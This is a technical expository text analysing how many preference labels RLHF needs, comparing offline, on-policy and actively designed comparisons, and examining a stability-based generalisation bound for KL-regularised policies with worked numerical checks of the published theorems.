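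If each round has 2,000 labels, only about 40 in the first batch are informative, meaning that they compare different responses. The estimated reward difference then has a standard error of 0.55, and the new policy typically gives the better response between 25% and 75% of the time. This policy is crude, but two of its responses differ at least 37% of the time, so the second batch contains about 750 or more informative comparisons. They reduce the standard error to 0.13, and the policy now gives the better response between 44% and 56% of the time. The learner would have needed about 38,000 labels to get 750 informative comparisons from the starting model alone.

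The first round lowered coverage from 25 to about 1.3 or less, which was most of the improvement. But in about 3% of runs, no label in the first batch favours the worse response. Maximum likelihood then pushes the estimate up to the limit on its length. If that limit is loose, the policy gives the better response almost every time, and the second batch is as uninformative as the first. The batches therefore have to be large enough for the initial coverage.

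### How many labels this saves

Let $C(r)$ denote the worst coverage among policies whose parameter is within distance $r$ of the optimal one. It is at most $e^{2r}$, so it falls to 1 as the policy approaches the optimum. Kim and colleagues prove that if the current error is $r_k$ and the next batch has $n$ labels, the next squared error is at most a constant times $C(r_k)/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. A smaller error improves coverage, which makes the next error smaller. With a large enough batch, the error shrinks by a fixed factor each round until it reaches the level set by label noise.

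Let $\rho$ be the largest possible length of $\theta^*$, and write $C$ for $C(\rho)$. In the worst case, a learner restricted to the starting model's responses needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels to reduce the parameter error to $\varepsilon$. Kim and colleagues prove this for one prompt with $d$ responses, where the optimal policy is nearly uniform but the starting model is badly skewed. The bound holds for every method of fitting the data, including pessimistic ones.

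They summarise the on-policy requirement as about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels. With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, leaving out constants, this would be 460 labels instead of a million. But their detailed result requires the larger of $C\log(\rho/\varepsilon)$ and $\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$, because estimating anything to within $\varepsilon$ from noisy labels takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, even with perfect coverage. If we treat $\rho$ as a constant too, the on-policy total is about 10,000, which is 100 times fewer than a million. Since $C$ cannot exceed $e^{2\rho}$, a coverage of $C=100$ implies that $\rho$ is at least 2.3. Using $\rho=2.3$ raises the on-policy total to about 53,000, which is about 19 times fewer than a million.

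The logarithm matters when the starting model is very poor. With $C$ equal to a million and the same $\varepsilon$, offline collection requires 10 billion labels and on-policy collection requires about 4.6 million. An error of 0.01 is also a strict target, since the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is at most the squared parameter error, or 0.0001. In terms of the suboptimality gap, the number of offline labels required grows like $C$ divided by the gap, which agrees with the fast rates under a KL penalty.

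The full constants are far larger. Even with its unspecified constant set to 1, the theorem requires more than a trillion labels per round for 1,000 features, rewards between −1 and 1, $C=100$ and an error that halves each round. This is partly because the theorem requires $V(\pi^*)$ to have full rank, a condition that fails or nearly fails when the optimal policy almost always gives the same response.

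Kim and colleagues also show that the batches need not be the same size. If coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches the optimum, a developer can start with a large batch, use smaller ones in the middle and finish with a large one for precision. The total number of comparisons is then roughly the first batch plus the last.

### Experiments with fresh comparisons

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model to supply the labels. The policy improved markedly over five rounds of on-policy DPO. When they instead made five passes over the first round's data, the gains soon stopped, and performance fell after the first pass. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for response length. The model scored 32.0% before training and 41.3%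 after three passes of offline DPO. With on-policy DPO, it scored 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds.

In the summarisation experiment, the on-policy run received new labels every round, so it used five times as many as the offline run. The result shows that new comparisons help more than repeated passes over old ones, but it doesn't test the prediction that on-policy collection needs fewer labels, which would require giving both runs the same number.

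Repeated rounds can also go wrong if each one penalises departure from the previous policy instead of the original reference policy. The closed form then applies at every round, so after $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, as if the penalty had been divided by $K$. In the chat experiment, REBEL, a method of this kind, peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. Kim and colleagues' modified version, which subtracts part of the reward already reflected in the policy, was still improving at 44.1%.

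### Choosing the most informative pairs

On-policy sampling draws comparisons at random, whereas optimal design, an older branch of statistics, chooses them by how informative their labels would be. Let $W=n\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ is again the feature covariance of the $n$ labelled pairs. The uncertainty about the reward difference of a new pair $z$ is roughly proportional to $z^\top W^{-1}z$, which a learner can calculate before anyone labels the pair.

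In Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem with 101 labels, annotators compared $a_1$ with $a_2$ 100 times and $a_2$ with $a_3$ once. The uncertainty is 0.01 for the first pair and 1 for the second. Another label on $a_2$ and $a_3$ would halve the larger uncertainty, while another label on $a_1$ and $a_2$ would reduce the smaller only from 0.01 to 0.0099. A learner that chose its own comparisons would therefore fix the problem that made the greedy policy fail.

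A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of $W$. Adding a pair multiplies this determinant by $1+z^\top W^{-1}z$. A G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty over all candidates. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that a suitable allocation of $n$ observations can reduce that maximum to $d/n$.

Kim and colleagues adapt the G-optimal design to comparisons within a prompt. They first find a design over the responses to each prompt, then choose how often to use each prompt. This keeps the largest uncertainty to at most $d^2/n$. In each of two rounds, the learner draws half its data from this fixed design and half from the current policy. The first round gives an estimate good enough for the resulting policy to cover the optimal one, and the second refines the estimate. The method needs on the order of $d\rho^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $\varepsilon$ now weights errors by $V(\pi^*)$.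 This result does not depend on the starting model's coverage or the full-rank assumption.

The design is difficult to compute because it requires going through every possible response to every prompt. A developer could restrict the computation to a list of candidate responses, but the guarantee would then apply only to those candidates. Kim and colleagues' language-model experiments do not include this sampler.

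Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the enumeration by applying the design to trajectories that the agent has already produced. Their method draws a reward parameter at random from a normal distribution centred on the current estimate, with the widest spread in the directions where the labels are least informative. It then trains a policy on that reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The draws vary most where the reward is uncertain, so the resulting policies explore there, and the learner doesn't have to solve the hard problem of directly finding the most informative policy.

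The agent collects unlabelled pairs of trajectories until labelling them all would increase the determinant of $W$ by a fixed factor. A greedy D-optimal procedure then chooses which pairs to send to annotators, and stops once the determinant reaches the same value. It may choose a pair more than once. The annotators can work in parallel because all the queries in a batch are ready at once.

However, the number of batches grows with the number of features. Suppose there are 100,000 pairs, feature vectors have length at most 1, and a batch ends when the determinant doubles. The bound then allows 133 batches with 10 features but about 6,700 with 1,000 features, or about 15 pairs per batch. The theory also doesn't guarantee a reduction in labels in the worst case. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, the method performed best of the three versions tested and used far fewer queries,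 but its labels came from the simulator's reward.

These designs aim to estimate the reward well in general. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* proves a bound on the number of labels in terms of the particular problem, not only the worst case. The motivation is applications such as medical assistance, where an expert may have to provide each label.

### What to compare a new response with

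Earlier bounds for online learning grew exponentially with the range of the rewards, for the same reason as the factor $\gamma$ in the maximum likelihood bound. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace this growth to the choice of response to compare against. Suppose two responses have rewards of 10 and 9, and the learner compares each with a response of reward 0. The better one loses about once in 22,000 comparisons and the other about once in 8,100, so it takes thousands of labels to tell them apart. If the learner compared them with each other, annotators would choose the better one 73% of the time.

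A method that always takes the second response from the starting model wastes more and more labels as the policy improves, because the new response nearly always wins. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore takes the second response from an opponent policy that it replaces at intervals. Within each interval, the learner looks for a policy that beats this opponent as often as possible, with a bonus for policies that might plausibly have a high win rate. The policy it finds becomes the next opponent.

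Even a poor opponent is useful at first. If the best response is far better than the opponent's, it wins almost every time, and a policy with nearly the same win rate must also be better than the opponent by a fixed amount. After about $R$ intervals, where $R$ is the reward range, the opponent is good enough for win rates to measure quality reliably. Chen and colleagues prove that when a response's reward exceeds the opponent's by at most 1, it falls short of the best response's reward by at most $20R$ times the difference in their win probabilities.

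The resulting bound on the number of labels is of order $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. It was the first bound of its kind to avoid an exponential, but $R^7$ also grows quickly. At a range of 10, $R^7$ is 10 million, while $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. Ignoring other factors, $R^7$ falls below $e^R$ only for ranges above about 21, though it falls below $e^{2R}$ at about 7. The main theorem also assumes that the probability of winning is linear in known features, and it lets the KL penalty shrink to zero as the number of labels grows.

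On language models, the gains over other online methods were modest. Three rounds of SE-POPO, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, gave a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 40.1%, compared with 38.2% for XPO, an earlier exploration method, and 36.1% for on-policy DPO. When the preference model that supplied the training labels judged responses to held-out prompts, the three win rates were within a percentage point of each other. A separate test of DPO varied only the source of one response in each pair. After three rounds, the policy beat the starting model 91.2% of the time when both responses came from the current policy, and 89.4% when one came from the starting model.

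Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that choosing comparisons poorly can harm learning itself, not only the guarantees that can be proved. They examine optimistic methods, which favour responses whose reward might be high given the data. In their example, one response has reward 1, two have reward 0, and the starting policy gives each a third of the time. If the first comparison is between the two bad responses, the method still rates both too highly relative to the good one, and its policy almost stops giving the good one. It then compares the bad responses with each other, which provides no information about how either compares with the good one. With an allowed reward range of 5 and $\beta=0.5$, there is at least a 16% chance that the gap stays above one half for the first 11,000 rounds.

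Taking one response from the starting model avoids this problem but fails when that model is poor, for the reason Chen and colleagues give. Li and Yan instead compare each new policy with the one just before it, and measure optimism relative to the current policy. The average gap then shrinks like $T^{-1/(\beta+2)}$ over $T$ rounds, with a constant that is polynomial in the reward range and the other parameters. For $\beta=0.5$, reducing the gap tenfold takes about 316 times as many rounds. Their theorem covers a single prompt with a finite list of responses. For tasks with many steps, Feng and Fu also recommend pairing new policies with older ones.

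### Gathering trajectories before labels

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to learn both how its actions change the situation and what people want, and only the second requires human feedback. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. The agent first explores and builds a model of the environment. Using that model, it finds pairs of policies whose average features differ most in directions not yet covered, and runs them to produce pairs of trajectories. Annotators then label all the pairs in one session, and the agent estimates the reward by maximum likelihood and trains a policy on it.

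The number of labels needed is of order $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\kappa$ corresponds to $1/\gamma$ in the maximum likelihood bound, and does not depend on how many situations or actions the environment has. An earlier method by Pacchiano and colleagues needed a label for every pair of trajectories, including those used only to learn the environment. If we ignore constants and the length of the task, then with 1,000 situations, 10 actions, 20 features and $\kappa=10$, the earlier method needs about 200 million labels divided by $\varepsilon^2$, while the new one needs 40,000 divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Both need about the same number of trajectories. Because the collection stage does not use the reward, the same trajectories can be used to learn several rewards.

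A language model gains less from this, because it has no environment to learn. The remaining benefit is that people label once and don't have to wait for training. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues object that nobody can efficiently find the most informative pair of policies, so they explore at random instead.

As in Zhu and colleagues' bound for whole trajectories, the exponential factor remains, and a single batch gives no chance to improve the opponent. Zhan and colleagues suggest asking people to compare two actions in the same situation, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards. The exponent then depends on how much reward one action can lose. In a task with 100 steps worth up to 1 each, the total reward can reach 100, but if the agent can recover from any mistake with a loss of 2, the exponent is only 2. These comparisons are harder for the annotator, who has to foresee what the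 best policy would do next.

### Slow labels, AI labellers and weak starting models

The main practical objection is that people cannot label fast enough to keep up with training. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) call online active learning from preferences infeasible in practice, because developers usually collect labels in fixed batches and train a reward model on them. This objection is strong against methods that need a label after every comparison, weaker against Kim and colleagues' two rounds, and has almost no force against a method with a single labelling session. Agnihotri and colleagues' own algorithm combines a fixed dataset with limited online exploration, although it updates after every label in the online phase.

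AI labellers are fast enough, but the policy learns their preferences, including their mistakes. If a labeller misjudges a reward difference by 0.5 and $\beta=0.5$, the policy can lose about 0.06, and more labels will not reduce the loss. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence that repeated training on signals from one AI annotator can cause overfitting or degenerate behaviour. Agnihotri and colleagues model an imperfect rater with one parameter for how well the rater knows the true reward and another for how consistently the rater acts on that knowledge. A learner that knows these parameters does better than one that doesn't, but a developer would have to estimate them.

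No labeller can help if the starting model never produces a good response. If the model produces the only good response once in a million tries, a batch of 10,000 pairs has a 2% chance of containing it. Kim and colleagues accept that any learner relying on such a model needs about $C$ samples before it can start to improve. This matters less under a strong KL penalty, because the optimal policy would rarely give the response either. But Li and Yan note that the best value of $\beta$ for InstructGPT was only about 0.01 to 0.02. With a reward range of 1 and $\beta=0.02$, the optimal policy could multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{50}$.

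A developer can avoid this problem by taking some responses from a different model that gives good responses more often. The lower bound depends on the coverage of whichever model wrote the responses, so this would reduce the number of labels needed.

### Label savings in language models

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google DeepMind. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Their online algorithm updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. It used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty about rewards, and used those estimates to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched an offline method that used 200,000. The team says earlier work on active exploration achieved two-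 to fivefold gains on a narrower range of prompts.

Two of their findings concern the training method rather than the choice of comparisons. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal prevented the collapse without requiring a lower learning rate. Updating the policy directly from labels, as on-policy DPO does, improved somewhat on the offline method but was not competitive with the version that kept a reward model.

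The labels came from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had trained on human feedback. Each label was sampled using the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumed, and the same reward model was used to evaluate the final policies. Chen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues also used models to label comparisons in their language-model experiments, so none of these results measures a saving in fresh human labels. Asghari and colleagues project that a million labels would match a billion offline, but this extrapolates the offline results to 5,000 times the largest dataset they tested.

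The online algorithm needs fewer labels but more computation and time. It samples 32 responses for every label, including those it uses only to update the policy. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 also takes about 312 rounds, and each round can start only after the previous one has finished. If people took a day to return each batch, collecting the labels would take more than ten months.

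## The view that a policy can generalise without the reward being recovered

Li, Yi and colleagues ask whether a policy trained on a limited set of prompts will do well on new ones even if training leaves part of the reward parameter undetermined. They object that earlier guarantees require coverage that data rarely provide when features have thousands of dimensions, and that earlier theory concentrates on fitting the reward and neglects the reinforcement learning stage. Some of the analyses above include that stage but assume the learner solves it exactly, whereas Li and colleagues also analyse the gradient steps.

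Their learner has the true rewards on its $n$ independent training prompts and averages exactly over responses. The reward is linear and $\beta=1$, so the candidate policies are $\pi_\theta\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi\rangle}$. Every feature vector has length at most $L$, and $\theta^*$ and every candidate $\theta$ have length at most $B$. The learner maximises $J_S(\theta)$, the KL-regularised objective averaged over the training prompts $S$, with the KL penalty computed exactly.

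*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026), a concurrent paper, helps to show which of these simplifications matter. It allows for a learned reward and for a penalty estimated from $K$ sampled responses per prompt. For a policy fixed in advance, the error from having only $n$ prompts is of order $1/\sqrt n$, and sampling the responses adds an error of order $1/\sqrt{nK}$. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty term clipped to between −1 and 1, the paper's 99% bounds on these errors are 0.052 and 0.026. Averaging over all responses is therefore a fairly harmless simplification, but assuming that the true reward is known is a much bigger one. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on its own training distribution, the paper's bound contains a term of at least 0.1 however many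 prompts the policy trains on.

### The training gradient

The whole argument rests on a formula for the gradient of $J_S$. For one prompt, the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy is $\langle\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle-\log Z_\theta(x)$, where $Z_\theta(x)$ is the policy's normalising constant. The objective for that prompt is therefore

$$f_\theta(x)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\langle\theta^*-\theta,\ \phi(x,a)\rangle\big]+\log Z_\theta(x).$$

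The gradient of $\log Z_\theta(x)$ is the policy's average feature vector, $\bar\phi_\theta(x)$. The first term depends on $\theta$ in two ways. Changing $\theta$ changes the probabilities, which contributes $V_x(\theta)(\theta^*-\theta)$, where $V_x(\theta)$ is the covariance of the features under $\pi_\theta$. It also changes the $\theta$ inside the brackets, which contributes $-\bar\phi_\theta(x)$ and cancels the gradient of $\log Z_\theta(x)$. Averaging over the training prompts gives

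$$\nabla J_S(\theta)=V_S(\theta)\,(\theta^*-\theta),\qquad V_S(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n V_{x_i}(\theta).$$

The feature covariance $V_S(\theta)$ weights each direction of the gradient by how much the policy's responses differ along it, so a direction in which they never differ gets no gradient. If $V_S(\theta)$ were the identity matrix, the gradient would point directly at the true parameter.

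It follows that $\theta^*$ is a stationary point, meaning a point where the gradient is zero, for every training set. If $\theta$ is also a stationary point, then $V_S(\theta)(\theta^*-\theta)=0$. Multiplying on the left by $(\theta^*-\theta)^\top$ gives the variance of $\langle\theta^*-\theta,\phi(x_i,a)\rangle$ over the responses to each training prompt, averaged over the prompts. This average is zero only if the two parameters' rewards differ by a constant on each prompt, in which case they give the same policy there. So although $J_S$ is generally not concave in $\theta$, a learner that reaches any stationary point has found a policy that is exactly optimal on the training prompts.

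In the earlier two-response example, the features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, and the true parameter is $(5,1)$. If the policy gives the first response with probability $p$, the formula gives a gradient of zero for $\theta_1$ and $p(1-p)(1-\theta_2)$ for $\theta_2$. Gradient ascent therefore takes $\theta_2$ to exactly 1 and leaves $\theta_1$ at its starting value. Adding the second prompt, with features $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, provides a gradient for $\theta_1$ too and makes $(5,1)$ the only stationary point, so two prompts with known rewards are enough to recover the whole parameter.

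### When the prompts cover every direction

Li and colleagues first consider the favourable case, in which the expected covariance $\mathbb E_x[V_x(\theta)]$ is positive definite. They assume that its smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda_0>0$ for every candidate parameter. If

$$n>\frac{128L^4}{\lambda_0^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+d\log\frac{432BL^5}{\lambda_0^2}\right),$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$, $V_S(\theta)$ is invertible for every candidate $\theta$, and $\theta^*$ is the only stationary point.

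For any one parameter, $V_S(\theta)$ is an average of $n$ independent matrices, so it is close to its expectation when $n$ is large. The proof establishes this for a fine grid of parameters and then uses continuity to extend it to the parameters in between. The number of points in a $d$-dimensional grid grows exponentially with $d$, which is where the factor $d$ comes from.

Known rewards allow exact recovery of $\theta^*$ at a finite $n$, whereas the maximum likelihood estimate from preference labels only approaches $\theta^*$ as $n$ grows. The known rewards contain no noise, so finding $\theta^*$ amounts to solving linear equations, and once there are enough independent equations, more data cannot improve the answer.

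Li and colleagues' own simulation shows that the threshold is far higher than necessary. Each prompt is one of 20 perpendicular unit vectors, and its two responses have that vector and its negative as features. One of the 20 is rare, with probability $p$, and the others are equally likely. The matrix $V_S$ is invertible exactly when all 20 have appeared, so the simulation trains no policy and only counts how often a sample of $n$ prompts contains them all, over 10,000 trials for each setting. If $p=0.01$, 459 prompts are enough for a 99% chance that all 20 appear. With $B=1$, $\lambda_0$ is about 0.0042, and the theorem's threshold is 2.5 billion prompts.

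The grid is the main source of this excess, and the proof does not need it. Every candidate policy gives positive probability to the same responses, so a direction with no variation under one parameter has none under any other. Invertibility at one parameter therefore implies invertibility at every parameter. (Li and colleagues prove a version of this for prompts whose responses have linearly independent features, which would limit each prompt to $d$ responses, but the argument here does not need that restriction.) The matrix Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of random matrices, then reduces the requirement to about $(L^2/\lambda_0)\log(d/\delta)$ prompts, where $\lambda_0$ is now the smallest eigenvalue at that one parameter. In the simulation, this comes to 760 prompts.

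### The feature coverage assumption

As with labelled pairs, too few prompts make full coverage impossible, because a prompt with $m$ responses adds at most $m-1$ dimensions to the range of $V_S$. Full coverage is also impossible, for any $n$, if the features of all sensible responses lie in a smaller subspace.

For these cases, Li and colleagues introduce the feature coverage assumption. Let $\theta_S$ be a stationary point of $J_S$. The assumption is that for every training set $S$, and for every prompt and response, including new ones,

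$$\phi(x,a)=V_S(\theta_S)\,b_S(x,a)+r_S(x,a),\qquad \|r_S(x,a)\|\le\tau_n,$$

where $\tau_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The first part is a combination of the columns of $V_S$. Those columns span the differences between the features of responses to the same training prompt, so this is the part of $\phi$ that training covers. The remainder $r_S$ is perpendicular to all those differences.

Suppose there are three features and the training prompts contain differences along only the first two. A new response with features $(0.6,\,0.3,\,0.02)$ then has the remainder $(0,\,0,\,0.02)$. Training gives no information about $\theta_3$, but an error of 5 in its estimate changes the response's reward by only 0.1. The assumption leaves $\theta_3$ undetermined and requires that no prompt depend on it much. This is weaker than requiring $V_S$ to have full rank, but Li and colleagues assume the $1/n$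 rate rather than deriving it from how prompts arise.

The assumption is about the feature vectors themselves, while $V_S$ contains only differences between them. Taken literally, the assumption fails in the two-response example above, where the vector $(1,1)$ keeps a remainder of $(1,0)$ however many copies of the prompt the learner sees. Zhu and colleagues' remedy of subtracting a reference vector also works here, using the features of one response to each prompt as the reference for that prompt.

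### Why stability implies generalisation

Li and colleagues use algorithmic stability to get from this assumption to a guarantee on new prompts. A learning method is uniformly stable with parameter $\gamma_{\text{stab}}$ if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's performance on any single example by at most $\gamma_{\text{stab}}$. Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced this definition in 2002.

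*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) gives a short proof that stability prevents overfitting on average. Suppose one policy is trained on a set $S$ that contains the prompt $x$, and a second is trained on the same set with $x$ replaced by a fresh prompt $x'$. Because the two prompts come from the same distribution, the second policy does as well on $x'$, on average, as the first does on $x$. The two training sets differ in only one example, so by stability the policies perform almost equally well on $x'$. The first policy therefore does almost as well, on average, on the unseen prompt $x'$ as on its training prompt $x$, and the average difference is at most $\gamma_{\text{stab}}$.

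In Li and colleagues' problem, stability follows from the gradient formula. Let $S'$ be the training set with one prompt replaced, and $\theta_{S'}$ a stationary point of $J_{S'}$. Since $J_S$ and $J_{S'}$ share all but one of their $n$ terms, the gradient of $J_S$ at $\theta_{S'}$ has length at most $4BL^2/n$. By the formula, a small gradient means $\theta_{S'}$ is close to $\theta^*$ in every direction $S$ covers. The same is true of $\theta_S$, because the gradient there is zero. The two parameters therefore assign nearly the same score to the covered part of any feature vector, and their scores for the remainder differ by at most $2B\tau_n$. Policies with nearly the same scores for all responses perform nearly equally well.

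The resulting stability parameter is at most

$$\frac{\Gamma_1}{n}+2BL\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma_1}{n}},\qquad
\Gamma_1=\sup_{S,S'}\left\{4nB\tau_n+\frac{8BL^3\,s_{\max}(V_S(\theta_S))}{s_+(V_S(\theta_S))\,s_+(V_S(\theta_{S'}))}\right\},$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and $s_+$ is its smallest positive one. The first term in $\Gamma_1$ accounts for the remainder, and it stays bounded because $\tau_n$ shrinks like $1/n$. The second is large when training covers some directions much more weakly than others.

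If $\Gamma_1$ is constant, the square root makes the stability parameter of order $1/\sqrt n$. The root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two policies by the square root of half their divergence. Li and colleagues bound that divergence by a multiple of the difference in scores. Their bound is loose, because the divergence is at most $\Delta^2/2$ when no score differs by more than $\Delta$. Using this squared bound instead would cancel the root and make the stability parameter of order $1/n$.

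Stability of order $1/\sqrt n$ was not always enough for a useful guarantee with high probability. The result of Hardt and colleagues applies on average over training sets, and a high-probability bound requires a more delicate argument. Bousquet and Elisseeff's original high-probability bound multiplies $\gamma_{\text{stab}}$ by $\sqrt n$, which here would leave a constant that does not shrink as $n$ grows. A 2018 improvement by Feldman and Vondrák would give $n^{-1/4}$. Li and colleagues use a later bound from *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019), which multiplies $\gamma_{\text{stab}}$ only by $\log n$ and a factor for the confidence level, and adds a sampling error of order $1/\sqrt n$.

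Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026) have since removed the $\log n$ in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. With $n=10{,}000$, this makes the stability term in the underlying inequality about 15 times smaller. They also cite a construction by Liu and Lu of stable algorithms whose generalisation error is of order $\gamma_{\text{stab}}+1/\sqrt n$ with constant probability, so no argument from stability alone can reduce the sampling error below order $1/\sqrt n$.

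### The bound on the suboptimality gap

A small generalisation error is not enough, since an untrained policy has one too. Li and colleagues therefore split the suboptimality gap of a trained policy $\hat\pi$ into three parts. With $\pi_S$ for the policy at the stationary point $\theta_S$, and $J_S(\pi)$ for a policy's average objective on the training prompts,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J_S(\pi_S)}_{\text{concentration}}+\underbrace{J_S(\pi_S)-J_S(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{J_S(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{generalisation}}.$$

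The concentration error reflects whether the training prompts happened to be easier or harder than average. Because $\pi_S$ is optimal on those prompts, $J_S(\pi_S)=J_S(\pi^*)$. This value is an average of $n$ independent numbers, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds its distance from $J(\pi^*)$. The optimisation error is the loss from stopping before training has converged, and is zero if the learner finds a stationary point exactly. The generalisation error is the part that stability controls.

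For an exact stationary point, the total is at most

$$\left(\frac{\Gamma_1}{n}+2BL\sqrt{\frac{\Gamma_1}{n}}\right)\log n\,\log\frac2\delta+6BL\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}+3BL\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\Gamma_1$ stays bounded, this is of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to a logarithm. Li and colleagues call the bound dimension-free because $d$ does not appear in it. Their explanation is that the learned policy depends on the subspace that training covers, while the directions outside it hardly affect any response.

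The bound still depends on the number of dimensions in that subspace. The eigenvalues of $V_S$ add up to at most $L^2$, so if the training prompts cover $k$ dimensions, the smallest positive eigenvalue is at most $L^2/k$, and $\Gamma_1$ is at least $8BLk$. With $k=1000$, $B=L=1$ and 99% certainty, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the reference policy has a gap of at most 0.5 before any training. The bound falls below 0.5 only when there are about 1.6 billion training prompts.

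Rare features cause a more serious difficulty. Suppose the responses to just one of the $n$ training prompts differ along a direction perpendicular to all the other differences. The corresponding eigenvalue of $V_S$ is at most $L^2/n$. If the largest eigenvalue stays roughly constant, the second term in $\Gamma_1$ grows like $n^2$, and the bound on the gap grows with $n$ instead of shrinking. Since $\Gamma_1$ is a worst case over all training sets, one such set is enough to make the bound grow. The theorem is therefore informative only if one can exclude training sets that barely cover a direction, and a large collection of varied prompts is likely to have some barely covered directions.

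### Gradient ascent

A real learner stops after a finite number of steps, where the gradient is small but not zero. The stability argument extends to this case because it needs only small gradients. Li and colleagues show that if gradient ascent takes $T$ steps of size $1/(8BL^3+L^2)$, the smallest gradient along the way has a length of order $T^{-1/2}$. They take the parameter with that gradient as the result. The same square root as before turns $T^{-1/2}$ into $T^{-1/4}$, and the suboptimality gap is of order

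$$T^{-1/4}+n^{-1/2}$$

up to logarithms. Taking $n^2$ steps makes the two terms equal.

Stochastic gradient ascent, which people use to save computation, uses one random training prompt per step instead of all $n$. Its steps shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, the smallest gradient is of order $T^{-1/4}$ up to logarithms, and the gap is of order $T^{-1/8}+n^{-1/2}$. Making the two terms in the gap match takes $n^4$ steps. For 1,000 prompts, ordinary gradient ascent would need a million steps through the whole training set, or a billion gradient calculations on single prompts. The stochastic version would need a trillion of these calculations. Finding its smallest gradient would also require a pass through all the prompts at every step. Li and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation and note that practitioners usually keep the last parameter, for which guarantees tend to require stronger assumptions.

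These rates come from results about general non-concave functions, and the gradient formula implies much faster ones. With step size $\eta$, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*=\big(I-\eta V_S(\theta_t)\big)(\theta_t-\theta^*).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the error in the covered directions by at most $1-\eta s$, where $s$ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V_S$ that the run encounters. Li and colleagues use this equation only to show that the parameters stay bounded, but it also implies that the error shrinks geometrically. With $B=L=1$, the step size is $1/9$. If $s=0.001$, about 83,000 steps reduce the error by a factor of 10,000. For 10,000 prompts, the published rate would require 100 million steps.

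The stochastic version can also converge geometrically with a constant step size. The randomness of the steps normally prevents this, because each example moves the parameter towards a different value. Here the gradient for every prompt is $V_x(\theta)(\theta^*-\theta)$, which is zero at $\theta^*$, so the noise dies away as the parameter approaches $\theta^*$. This requires the rewards to be exact and exactly linear. If a learned reward had errors that varied between prompts in a way no single parameter could fit, the gradients would not all be zero at the same parameter, and the noise would persist.

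### Why longer training helps

Li and colleagues point out that their stability bound improves as $T$ grows, whereas standard results for non-convex problems get worse. Hardt and colleagues analyse stochastic gradient descent run on two datasets that differ in one example. The two runs are identical until they first use that example, and each later step can push them further apart. If the step size at step $t$ is at most $c/t$, the stability bound after $T$ steps grows like $T^{q/(q+1)}/n$, where $q$ is $c$ times a constant that measures how quickly the gradient can change. With $q=1$, 100 times as many steps make the bound ten times worse.

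The bound gets worse because the two runs can settle in different places in a general non-convex problem. Hardt and colleagues prove a better bound for losses that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. That bound is of order $1/n$ and does not depend on the number of steps.

Charles and Papailiopoulos (2017), in *Stability and Generalization of Learning Algorithms that Converge to Global Optima*, go further and prove bounds that improve as training converges, without requiring convexity. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which for a training loss $F$ with minimum $F_{\min}$ is

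$$\tfrac12\|\nabla F(w)\|^2\ \ge\ \mu\,\big(F(w)-F_{\min}\big)\quad\text{for some }\mu>0.$$

A small gradient then guarantees a nearly optimal loss. Their stability bound is the sum of a term proportional to the remaining gradient, which shrinks with further training, and a term of order $1/(\mu n)$, which doesn't. As in Li and colleagues' argument, if the solutions for two similar datasets are close together and training approaches a solution, then more training brings the runs on the two datasets closer.

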